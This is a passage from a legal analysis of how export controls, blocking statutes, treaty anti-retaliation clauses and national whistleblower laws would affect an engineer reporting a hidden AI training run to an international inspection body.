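Chip designs are more clearly covered. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* lists blueprints, plans and engineering specifications as technology. The November rule requires licences for advanced AI chips and related technology going to China and many other countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An engineer with evidence about chips would therefore have to consider where the inspection body is headquartered.

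### The engineer's evidence, item by item

Suppose the engineer has the log file, a list of the staff who worked on the run and a copy of the model weights, and is willing to describe the run aloud. The table covers the case where an official of State B receives each item. If the inspection body receives it instead, the doubts about French and Chinese law described above favour the engineer.

| Item | France | Switzerland, Article 271 | China, Articles 36 and 41 | EU data protection | US export controls |
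|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file | Covered | Unlikely if unsolicited | Covered | Only if it identifies people | Unlikely, unless it shows how to build the model |
| Staff names | Doubtful | Possible | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Model weights | Covered | Unlikely if unsolicited | Covered | Usually not covered | Depends on the destination and any special order |
| Spoken account | Covered | Possible if inspectors hold an interview in Switzerland | Probably not covered | Only if it repeats personal data from files | Only if it explains controlled technology |

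Scheduling logs often record which employee started each job, so a file that looks technical can contain personal data. A whistleblower could replace the names with codes, but editing the file makes it harder for inspectors to confirm that it is genuine. One solution is to send the edited copy first and keep the original unchanged.

Inspectors can use the staff list to decide whom to interview, but it also exposes colleagues who never chose to take part. If the list leaks, State A may treat them as suspects. Job titles without names would often be enough at first.

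Weights carry the greatest risk and add little to the proof that a run took place. The engineer could instead send a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights file that nobody can use to rebuild the model. If State A later shows the inspectors a model, they can compute its hash and check whether it is the same file.

A spoken account avoids most of these laws, with France the main exception. China's statute defines data as recorded information, which excludes memories. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024) that speaking can count as processing personal data, but only if the information comes from a filing system or is meant for one. Inspectors who questioned the engineer in Switzerland by video link would themselves risk violating Article 271, because questioning witnesses is a classic official act. They could avoid that risk by meeting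 the engineer in another country.

### Enforcement

Blocking statutes have produced very few convictions. The only well-known French one is from 2007, against a lawyer who was fined €10,000 for trying to get information from a former director of a French insurer for use in an American lawsuit. Alerion Avocats, a Paris law firm, describes the case as the only time France's highest court has enforced the statute. Published penalties under China's Article 36 are hard to find.

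In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people injured when a French-built plane crashed in Iowa sued the manufacturers, which refused to produce documents because French law forbade it. The Supreme Court held that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. Judges should weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available by other means, and what each country stands to lose. American courts have usually ordered production, partly because they consider a French prosecution unlikely.

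That case law is of little help to the engineer because it concerns companies that a foreign court has ordered to produce documents, and the engineer is volunteering them. It also describes how foreign judges treat a blocking statute, while a judge in State A would apply the statute as ordinary criminal law, with no duty to weigh State B's interest in the truth. Such statutes are rarely enforced, which is some comfort, but a government that wants to punish a particular person can still prosecute under one, especially if the offence is easier to prove than treason.

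The United States enforces export controls far more often, mostly against companies. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But individuals do go to prison. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, was sentenced to four years in 2009 for breaking arms export rules, in part by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students see technical data from an Air Force drone project. The data largely did not leave his university.

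### A standing licence for treaty bodies

The simplest remedy is a standing licence, a rule that permits certain transfers to a treaty body without an application. American law already has one for chemical weapons inspections, in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It allows the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including what inspectors see there and what people tell them. The parallel exception for the International Atomic Energy Agency covers only goods and software.

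Copying the chemical weapons rule would still leave gaps in the engineer's protection. The rule is limited to an "inspection site", and a laboratory that State A never declared may not be one when the engineer makes the report. The rule also excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States, and a government could easily exclude model weights too. A licence for AI reports would have to cover any person, any site and reports that nobody requested.

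Governments would object that a spy could use such a licence to pass valuable technology to an inspector seconded from a rival state. This objection is serious for weights and chip designs, but much less so for logs, hashes and spoken accounts. The licence could therefore cover logs, hashes and spoken accounts immediately and let weights move only through a secure facility, as Baker and colleagues propose for digital transfers in general. The chemical weapons rule also contains useful safeguards, since it allows the exception only if confidential business information is strictly protected.

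Blocking statutes and data protection laws need less rewriting, because the French statute already makes an exception for treaties and the GDPR allows transfers based on international agreements. The treaty could state that individuals may send evidence of a violation to the inspection body, and that the body is an authorized recipient under each party's transfer laws. Parties such as China and Switzerland could add that such reports count as approved in advance. The engineer would then not need State A's permission to report the violation.

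## Treaty clauses that forbid punishing reporters

A licence to send evidence abroad would not stop the laboratory from dismissing the engineer, or State A from charging the engineer with something else. To prevent this, the treaty needs a clause that forbids punishing people who report. Treaties on corruption, the environment, torture and international crimes contain such clauses, as do the rules of international sport, but no major arms control treaty does.

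### What existing clauses require

The UN Convention against Corruption has more than 190 parties but the weakest wording. Under Article 33, each party "shall consider" protecting people who report corruption to the competent authorities from "unjustified treatment", so a government can comply by considering protection and rejecting it. The article also leaves open whether the competent authorities can be foreign.

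The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 agreement among mostly European and Central Asian states, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Article 3(8) requires parties to ensure that people who exercise these rights "shall not be penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way". The duty is firm, but it protects people only when they exercise rights that the convention grants. If an AI treaty copied the clause without also giving individuals a right to report, State A could argue that the engineer had not exercised a treaty right.

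The Escazú Agreement, the Latin American and Caribbean counterpart to the Aarhus Convention, took effect in 2021. Article 9 requires parties to guarantee environmental defenders a safe environment and to "prevent, investigate and punish" attacks, threats and intimidation. The duty to punish attackers goes beyond Aarhus. But the article is mainly about violence, and it does not mention prosecution of defenders by the state.

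The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002, lets a UN subcommittee and national bodies visit prisons and other places of detention. Articles 15 and 21 forbid any authority or official to order, apply, permit or tolerate a sanction against someone for giving these visitors information, "whether true or false". Prisoners can seldom prove what happened in a cell, because the guards control the evidence, so a threat to punish false statements would also silence people telling the truth. An engineer who reports a treaty violation faces the same difficulty when the state controls the records needed to prove it.

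The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes "retaliating against a witness for giving testimony" a crime under Article 70, with a maximum sentence of five years. Each party must also extend its own laws against obstructing justice to cover interference with the court. The protection against retaliation begins only once a witness has testified, so it does not cover someone who has only sent documents to an investigator. The best-known convictions under the article, of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates in 2016, were for corruptly influencing defence witnesses, not for retaliation.

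The World Anti-Doping Code is a set of rules that sports bodies and their members accept, not a treaty. Since 2021, Article 2.11 has forbidden athletes and other people under the Code to threaten or retaliate against someone who reports doping in good faith. The penalty is a ban from sport for between two years and life. Unlike the treaty clauses, this rule directly binds colleagues and managers, who do much of the retaliating. An AI treaty could require laboratories and their senior staff to accept the same rule as a condition of using large numbers of AI chips.

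The table shows what each clause would do for the engineer if the AI treaty had copied it.

| Clause | Dismissal by the laboratory | Prosecution by State A | A report that turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption convention, Article 33 | No protection unless State A chooses to legislate | The same | Protection only for reports on reasonable grounds |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 3(8) | State A must prevent it | A breach, if the treaty gives a right to report | Not mentioned |
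| Escazú Agreement, Article 9 | Indirect protection at most | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Torture protocol, Article 15 | Officials may not permit or tolerate it | A breach | Full protection |
| Rome Statute, Article 70 | Possibly a crime, but only after testimony | The same | Deliberately false testimony is itself a crime |
| Anti-Doping Code, Article 2.11 | Managers risk exclusion from the field | No protection | Protection for good faith |

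### Chemical, nuclear and test-ban treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on people who report violations. Its annex on confidentiality defines confidential information largely by the damage that disclosure could do to a state, so it protects a state's secrets better than a source's name. Only a member state can demand a surprise inspection, so an employee with evidence must persuade a government to request one.

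*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards protect informants from their own governments. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not taken effect, an employee's account cannot even be the basis for an inspection request. The request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that states collect, such as satellite images.

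The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is a proposed treaty that lawyers, scientists and physicians drafted in 1997 and revised in 2007. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. It would oblige people to report violations to an international agency, and this duty would override national security laws and employment contracts. States could not arrest or prosecute anyone for a report made in good faith. Anyone harmed by a national decision made because of a report could appeal to the agency, whose ruling would be final, and anyone in danger at home would have a right to asylum in every other member state.

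This is essentially Clark and Sohn's 1958 scheme with an appeal added. Governments never negotiated on the text, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contains none of these protections. Governments would probably find the appeal hardest to accept, because it would let an international agency overrule a national court in a case about military secrets.

### Complaints under the Aarhus Convention

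Article 3(8) of the Aarhus Convention had little effect for two decades. Weber (2022) called it a "sleeping beauty", because the convention's compliance committee had heard only a handful of complaints about it. In October 2021 the parties created a rapid response mechanism under a special rapporteur on environmental defenders, and in June 2022 they elected Michel Forst, who had held a similar UN post for human rights defenders in general. Anyone under threat can write to Forst without a lawyer and without first going through the national courts. Forst can then write to the government, make a public statement or request protective measures within days, according to Coiley (2026), in *Who Protects Environmental Defenders?*

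Forst received 95 complaints up to September 1, 2025, and 93% of them concerned events inside a party's territory. *UN Special Rapporteur reveals global complaints on environmental defender harassment* (Forst, 2025) reports that 55% of complaints alleged retaliatory or disproportionate criminal proceedings, or a risk of them. Another 27% involved threats or attacks, and 20% involved lawsuits meant to silence critics. Complaints against the state most often named prosecutors and courts, the police, or politicians. About 58% of complaints came from someone other than the victim, which matters when the victim is already detained.

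In response, Forst sent letters of allegation in 25 cases and took immediate measures in six. By September 2026 the total had passed 115 complaints from 23 countries, Coiley reports. These figures show that people use the mechanism and that Forst acts on some complaints, but not how often a government dropped a charge as a result.

Britain's response to Forst's first referral to the compliance committee shows how a government can contest the clause. The referral consists of three letters about Britain's treatment of climate protesters, according to No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers. One concerns a man held on remand for 113 days, and another a doctor who faced professional discipline after a protest. The British government replied that Article 3(8) does not apply because the convention contains no right to civil disobedience. The committee had the matter on its agenda for February 2026,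 but still had to settle its procedure for such referrals, almost four years after Forst's election.

Britain's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to people who block roads, because the convention does not mention blocking roads. State A would make the same argument about the engineer. A treaty could rule it out with one sentence giving every individual the right to send evidence to the inspection body.

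Lack of money is another weakness. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, reports that parties have not paid the voluntary contributions on which the convention depends, so Forst has few resources for complaints or country visits, and the committee can take years to decide a case. Martins, who writes for a campaign group, believes that some parties withhold money on purpose because they dislike criticism, but the shortage alone doesn't prove that. Even so, compulsory contributions are safer than voluntary ones for a treaty body that investigates its own funders.

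### The UN's count of reprisals

Since 2010 the UN secretary-general has published an annual report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the organization on human rights. The latest, published in September 2026, covers the year to April 30 and names 32 states, according to allAfrica's *Report Warns of Reprisals Against Those Who Engage With the UN* (2026). At least 43 people and four organizations suffered reprisals outside their home countries, including detention, assault, surveillance and the confiscation of passports. More than half of the named countries had applied, passed or amended laws that restrict civil society.

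The report left out verified claims about four more countries because publishing them would have endangered the victims, according to *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026), by the campaign group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). Eight of the 32 states, including China, France, India and Egypt, sit on the Human Rights Council, which debates the report. A year earlier, ten of 32 did, according to ISHR's *UN flags repression of defenders, including by Human Rights Council members*.

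These counts include only cases that victims were willing to have published, and many people stay silent for fear of worse, so the counts are a poor measure of how likely a reporter is to suffer reprisals. The previous year's report, United Nations (2025), contains better evidence. When the UN's agency for women surveyed 55 women who had briefed the Security Council in 2024, 25 replied, and seven of them reported concerns about reprisals. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects, had handled 152 cases by April 2025, and 62 of them (41%) included allegations of reprisals. The survey is small and the panel's figure counts allegations, but both suggest that retaliation is a common risk for people who complain to an international body.

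The torture protocol has the strongest wording but little record of enforcement. According to the United Nations, in the year to April 2025 its subcommittee dealt with one alleged reprisal, against a detainee it had met on a visit in 2023, and raised it with the country's ombudsperson. The subcommittee can also stop visiting. In 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda, partly because people it interviewed might face reprisals, and it abandoned the visit the next year. That spared future interviewees that risk, but the subcommittee never finished its planned inspections of places of detention.

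Reviews under the corruption convention contain even less information about individuals, and nobody counts how many reporters lost their jobs or went to prison. Governments have examined each other's laws on Article 33 since 2010, and weak or missing protection for people who report is among the shortcomings they record most often. They usually recommend that the state consider passing a law, since the article requires no more than that. The rules describe the process as non-punitive, and a state may keep the full report on itself secret and publish only a summary.

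### Why retaliation costs states so little

When a state imprisons one of its own citizens, no other state suffers a loss, but other parties to the treaty may still be able to complain. In 2012 the International Court of Justice allowed Belgium to bring a case against Senegal under the torture convention without showing special injury, because every party has an interest in the others' compliance. However, Forst told Coiley that one government seldom raises another's treatment of an individual.

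Retaliation is also hard to prove when it takes the form of an ordinary prosecution, as in over half of Forst's complaints. State A would charge the engineer with disclosing secrets rather than with helping inspectors. The statute would also apply to real spies, and the court would convict on accurate evidence. A treaty body would then have to show that a lawful conviction was a reprisal.

Even when a treaty body finds a breach, it can usually only write letters and publish reports. This sometimes works. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg credit the Aarhus compliance committee with coaxing parties into compliance through dialogue, and the European Union changed its rules on access to justice in 2021 after critical findings. But changing a procedural rule is far easier for a government than freeing someone who has exposed it. Attention also fades, and a submission by ISHR (2026) lists unresolved cases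 that earlier UN reports described but later ones no longer follow up.

Belarus is a rare example of a state that faced consequences for retaliation. Its government closed an anti-nuclear group that had worked with an expert body of the Aarhus Convention, and the other parties imposed sanctions in 2021, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog. The sanctions suspended the country's special rights and privileges under the convention. Such a penalty works only if the state would rather accept it than leave the treaty. Belarus withdrew in 2022, and the remaining activists lost whatever protection Article 3(8) had given them.

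Governments may be more willing to enforce such a clause in an inspection treaty than in a human rights treaty, which protects people whom other governments have little reason to care about. Under an AI treaty, the other parties need insiders to come forward, and each unpunished reprisal makes the next insider less likely to do so. State B would therefore have a security interest in protecting the engineer. But it would also want to keep State A in the treaty, and might decide that protecting one engineer is not worth a crisis.

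### The draft AI treaty's Article X

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted detailed protections for AI whistleblowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed such protections. MIRI's text has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence and would create an international agency. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. *An International Agreement*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. The whistleblower clauses, in Article X, are nearly identical in both.

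Suppose State A had joined the book's version of the treaty, which bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requires parties to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they start. A hidden run in either range would violate the treaty.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* covers anyone who "in good faith" gives the agency or a party "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as an undeclared data center, prohibited training or a false declaration. It would not cover a report to a newspaper. Employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers qualify, as do family members and close associates who help or are at risk. The engineer clearly qualifies, and could write to State B's government instead of the agency and keep the protection, which almost no national law allows.

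The list of retaliation is open-ended and includes dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, threats, imprisonment, restrictions on movement and "civil or criminal actions". Parties must prohibit and prevent such acts, so State A would be responsible for the laboratory's conduct as well as its own. The phrase "civil or criminal actions" helps the engineer most because it covers both the laboratory's lawsuit and the state's prosecution.

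The draft also voids any contract term that would limit a protected disclosure, explicitly including confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. That would defeat the laboratory's claim under the employment contract. A trade secret claim does not depend on a contract, so the engineer would have to rely on the ban on civil actions.

The agency must keep secure and confidential reporting channels that people can use anonymously, and each party must set up a domestic channel that works with them. The agency and the parties may reveal a reporter's identity only when "strictly necessary", and an unauthorized disclosure itself violates the treaty. The European Commission's treatment of Stanley Adams would have breached this rule. The engineer should still avoid the domestic channel, because State A would run it.

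If the engineer has to flee, parties must offer the engineer and their family asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit. This goes well beyond ordinary refugee law, though it can help only people who manage to leave.

Mistreating a whistleblower also violates the treaty and is handled through the same procedure as hiding a data center. A party raises its concern, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and an executive council can then decide whether a violation took place. Few existing treaties treat harm to a whistleblower as seriously as the breach they reported.

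### Gaps in the draft

The most serious omission is that Article X voids contracts but has no similar rule for statutes such as secrecy laws. State A would break the treaty by prosecuting the engineer, but in a country where treaties need legislation to take effect, the judge would still apply the Official Secrets Act or its equivalent. The draft should require each party to amend its secrecy, trade secret and export laws before the treaty takes effect for it. These amendments could follow the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention's rule of precedence or the narrower German exception for arms control breaches.

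Governments would resist lifting secrecy law for reporters as long as the draft protects reports to any party, because citizens could then legally give secrets directly to a rival's intelligence service. A reasonable compromise would lift secrecy law only for reports to the agency and keep the weaker ban on retaliation for all other reports.

The draft does not define "good faith", so State A could treat the phrase as a test of motive. "Credible" raises a similar problem. State A's prosecutors and courts would apply both terms long before any international body looked at the case. A reasonable belief standard would leave State A less room to argue. The draft also does not say who bears the burden of proof, and requiring State A to prove that any harm after a report had another cause would limit its arguments too.

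In the November version, the promise of confidentiality conflicts with another clause. Article X(4)(b) of *An International Agreement* requires the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything. Read literally, this includes reporters' names, so the US government would learn the name of an American engineer who reported a hidden American run. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general one, but reporters should not have to risk prison on that argument. The clause needs an explicit exception for anything that could identify a source.

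The versions also differ in who judges a breach. In the book's version, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. No state has a veto, but nothing stops a member from voting on its own case. China and France, both named in the latest UN report on reprisals, would have permanent seats. In the November version, the council begins with only the United States and China, and an inspection needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection into whether it had punished a whistleblower.

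Whichever council decides, the engineer cannot start the procedure, because only a party can raise a concern. The measures listed in the draft are also designed for a dangerous AI project: extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and a recommendation of "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. They are so disproportionate to one dismissal or arrest that the council would probably use none of them. The list is not exhaustive, so the council could perhaps demand the engineer's release, but the draft gives the engineer no right to release, reinstatement or compensation.

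A rapporteur on the Aarhus model would fill much of this gap with little added burden. The engineer or a relative could write directly to the rapporteur, who could ask State A within days to suspend the prosecution. Smaller penalties, such as taking away State A's vote on the council until it released the engineer, would also be easier to use.

The draft also mentions "incentives" for whistleblowers but offers no reward. According to the November report, MIRI's researchers hesitated because, although payments might bring in more evidence, governments may see them as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Leaving rewards out seems wise for a treaty between rivals.

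The book's version has much stronger withdrawal terms than the Aarhus Convention. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or disable them under the agency's supervision. State A could not escape criticism as easily as Belarus did. But the draft does not say whether people who reported before the withdrawal keep their protection afterwards, and State A could wait a year before arresting the engineer.

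## How far national anti-retaliation laws reach abroad

Until a treaty requires State A to protect the engineer, they depend on national laws against retaliation. State A's law may be weak. State B's may be better, but it will usually cover only people who work in State B. American courts have explained this limit in detail, and their rulings matter to people in many countries who work for American AI companies.

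### The presumption against extraterritoriality

A national law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to people or conduct outside the country. American courts presume that an act of Congress has no such reach unless Congress indicates otherwise. They reason that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind and that applying American law abroad can cause clashes with other countries.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in the United States for fraud. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the law they relied on covers only share dealings in the United States, even though some of the alleged deception happened in Florida. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the court turned this reasoning into a two-step test that federal courts have used ever since, according to the Transnational Litigation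 Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026).

A US judge first asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad. General words such as "no employer" are not enough. If it did not, the judge identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects. The law then applies only if the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States, regardless of where other events happened.

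The choice of focus can therefore decide a whistleblower's case. An employee in Hong Kong who reports a fraud on American investors might have a claim if the law's focus is fraud, but has no claim if its focus is employment. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, a law review article, cites the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's criticism that the test requires Congress to be emphatic but lets judges decide which domestic contacts count.

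### Four employees outside the United States

Two American statutes have produced most of the case law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately protects people who report securities violations.

Federal appeals courts ruled against employees abroad who brought claims under these statutes in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2006), *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014), *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022) and the Ninth Circuit's *Daramola v. Oracle America* (2024).

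| Employee | Workplace | Report | Alleged retaliation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben Carnero | Argentina and Brazil, for subsidiaries of an American medical equipment maker | False invoices and inflated sales, to supervisors at the parent company | Dismissal from both subsidiaries | Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply |
| Liu Meng-Lin | A Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company | Suspected bribes to Chinese and North Korean officials, to superiors | Loss of authority, demotion, dismissal | Dodd-Frank does not apply |
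| Christopher Garvey | Hong Kong, for a subsidiary of the American bank Morgan Stanley | Suspected securities violations, to superiors in New York | Pay cut and pressure that led him to resign | Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply |
| Tayo Daramola | Montreal, working remotely for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary | Suspected fraud on customers, to Oracle America and the SEC | Removal from a project and a lower rating, after which he resigned | Neither act applies |

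Carnero's case was decided before the two-step test existed, but the judges still looked for a clear sign that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. They found that Congress had discussed gaps in the laws of American states, especially Texas, but had never mentioned employees in other countries. Congress had also given the Labor Department, which handles complaints, only 60 days to investigate and no powers to do so abroad.

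Liu's case was the easiest to decide because the employee, the employer, the alleged bribery, the report and the dismissal were all outside the United States. Liu mainly argued that American law applied because Siemens had shares listed in New York. Judge Gerard Lynch replied that a listing alone does not make a company's conduct worldwide subject to American securities law.

Garvey had much stronger links to the United States. He was an American citizen, reported to New York, travelled there to help with the investigation and said that managers there had directed the retaliation. Judge Harry Edwards held that the focus of the Sarbanes-Oxley provision is the employment relationship, so the outcome depended on where Garvey worked and what his contract provided. He worked only in Asia, under a contract governed by Hong Kong law. Edwards did not decide whether an employee abroad could have close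 enough ties to the American parent company for the law to apply.

Daramola came closer to that exception. His supervisors and customers were in the United States, and he worked on Oracle's American servers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, still held that his job was in Canada because he lived there, had a Canadian employer and had agreed that Canadian law would apply. It also rejected his claim under California's general whistleblower law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees through the same labor code, so a court might well limit its reach in the same way.

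### Who must receive the report

Even employees in the United States must report to the SEC to be protected under Dodd-Frank. The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported possible securities violations to senior management (MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). In February 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the act did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC (SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The report must also come before the retaliation (Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, 2018).

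An engineer in California who reported a hidden training run only to an inspection body abroad would fail this test. Sarbanes-Oxley would not help much either, because its list of recipients for reports includes no foreign or international body. The engineer could send the SEC a copy first, but this would help only if the hidden run also involved a securities violation, such as misleading investors.

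### Rewards for people the law does not protect

Dodd-Frank also created the SEC's reward program, which pays people abroad. In September 2014, less than six weeks after Liu lost his appeal, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million, then its largest, to someone living in another country. The SEC reasoned that an award is sufficiently connected to the United States whenever the information leads to a successful American enforcement case. Yet the same person could have been fired for reporting and had no claim under the act.

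Lynch had explained that the two parts of the act might differ because paying someone for information interferes far less with another country's sovereignty than regulating how a foreign company treats its local staff. The distinction makes sense for governments, but it leaves the whistleblower with the risk. The SEC pays only if its case brings sanctions of more than $1 million, and the money can come years after the whistleblower is fired. Employees of foreign governments, including ministry officials, cannot receive awards.

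The program's awards have also fallen. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), down from more than $255 million to 47 people a year earlier (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Totals vary widely because a few large cases can dominate a year, so the fall does not by itself show a change of policy.

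The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, though two people sent some 12,000 of them. Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China were the largest foreign sources. The report does not give the number of awards to people abroad. It does say that foreign elements in a violation can justify a higher award, because such cases are harder to detect without an insider. The SEC therefore values these tips partly because they come from places where American law does not protect the people who send them.

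### Britain and Germany

British courts ask how strongly a job is connected to Britain. The leading case is *Lawson v Serco* (2006), in which the House of Lords decided three claims for unfair dismissal together. One claimant, Stephen Lawson, had worked in security for a British company at a Royal Air Force base on Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic. The Employment Rights Act 1996 had no provision on how far it reached abroad, so the judges worked out which employees Parliament could reasonably have meant to cover.

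The law ordinarily protects employees who are working in Britain when they are dismissed. It also covers employees who travel constantly, such as airline pilots, if they are based in Britain. People who live and work abroad are covered only exceptionally, for example if a British newspaper posts them overseas as correspondents or they work in what amounts to a British enclave. Lawson won because the military base where he worked was such an enclave.

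In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied the test to a man who lived in England and worked in Libya for 28 days at a time. The court found the connection strong enough, partly because his employer had assured him that British law would protect him. Tribunals use the same approach for whistleblowing claims. This approach is more flexible than the American test, and a foreign-law clause in the contract cannot by itself remove the protection. But someone in Garvey's position, living and working only in Hong Kong for a local subsidiary, would probably lose in Britain too.

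German courts start with the EU's Rome I Regulation, which decides which country's law governs a contract. An employer and employee may choose a law, but their choice cannot take away the employee's mandatory protections under the law that would otherwise apply. That is usually the law of the country where the employee habitually works, and a temporary posting abroad does not change that country. An American company therefore cannot avoid German dismissal law by putting a California-law clause in a Berlin engineer's contract.

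A German case from May 2025 shows how local law can help someone who reports abroad. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), an employee reported her employer's misleading environmental claims to American and German authorities. The SEC fined the employer in September 2023, and Frankfurt prosecutors fined it in April 2025. In February 2025, while the German investigation was still open, her supervisor told her not to discuss her work with outsiders, including her lawyer. A labour appeals court in Hesse found the instruction too broad and confirmed that courts can issue injunctions to protect whistleblowers. It refused to issue one because the employer had already withdrawn the unlawful part of the instruction. Since she had also reported to German authorities, the case does not settle whether someone who reports only to a foreign authority would receive the same protection.

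### Three jobs at AI companies

Suppose an American AI company employs a researcher in London through a British subsidiary and fires the researcher for reporting a hidden training run. Garvey's and Daramola's cases suggest that the American statutes would not apply, even if executives in San Francisco ordered the dismissal. A researcher who normally worked in California and was only visiting London would have a better claim, because the Labor Department looks at the permanent or principal worksite.

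British law covers the London job and gives the strongest protection to reports made to the employer or to a regulator on an official list. The SEC and international inspectors are not on that list, so the researcher would have to meet stricter conditions when reporting to them, including that the report was reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain. The personal gain rule exempts rewards payable under an "enactment", which probably means British legislation. A researcher who reported to the SEC hoping for an award could therefore lose British protection.

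In the second case, a worker in Nairobi labels training data for an outsourcing company hired by the American laboratory. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids retaliation by a listed company and its contractors, but only for jobs in the United States. In *Carnero*, Judge Levin Campbell gave the coverage of contractors as a reason not to apply the act abroad, since doing so would extend protection to "countless employees in countless areas around the world", a group that includes the labeller.

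Kenya's Employment Act bars dismissal for bringing a well-founded complaint against the employer, and its Bribery Act protects people who report bribery. Neither clearly covers a report that an overseas client is breaking an AI treaty. The outsourcing company could also avoid dismissing the worker by letting a short contract expire. But Kenyan courts have been willing to hear claims against foreign technology companies. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued both Sama and Meta over his working conditions and dismissal. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was not based there. A labour court rejected this argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. The rulings decided only that the claim could be heard in Kenya, but they suggest that a labeller may have more success suing the American company in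 Nairobi than in California.

The third employee is an Indian engineer who works at the company's California office on an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers. American anti-retaliation law applies because the job is in the United States, whatever the engineer's nationality. But the visa depends on the job, and after a dismissal H-1B workers generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country.

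A retaliation claim takes much longer. Garvey filed his complaint in August 2016 and received the Labor Department's first decision, a dismissal, more than seven months later. The engineer could continue a claim from India, but getting the old job back would require permission to return. This can discourage a report even if the employer never mentions the visa. A simple remedy would be to let the engineer stay and work until the first decision on a retaliation complaint. To deter false claims, officials could first check that the complaint has some supporting evidence.

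### Should the laws reach further?

Carnero argued that fraud at a foreign subsidiary can hurt American investors as much as fraud at home. Campbell accepted that this had "some force", and a law review comment, *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (Nutt, 2006), argues that a test based on effects in the United States could have led to the opposite result. The argument seems stronger for AI. If a treaty limits training runs, a company could move prohibited work to a subsidiary in a country where employment law gives little protection to the staff who see it.

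Denying protection can also change where people report. After Liu's case, a JD Supra commentary warned companies that foreign employees might skip internal channels and go straight to the SEC to avoid being identified. That could help regulators, but companies would lose the chance to correct a problem early.

The objection that these laws intrude on other states' sovereignty is still substantial. Carnero wanted his job back, so an American judge would have had to order companies in Argentina and Brazil to employ him. Those countries have their own labour laws and courts, and Carnero had already begun proceedings in Argentina. If the United States could regulate jobs in Buenos Aires, China could claim the same power over a Chinese company's staff in California, and might use it to punish disclosures.

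Congress has dealt with this problem in other laws by stating how far they reach. In 1984 it extended the ban on age discrimination to American citizens working abroad for American companies or their subsidiaries, except where this would conflict with local law. In 1991, after the Supreme Court ruled that the main law against employment discrimination did not apply abroad, Congress extended that law in a similar way.

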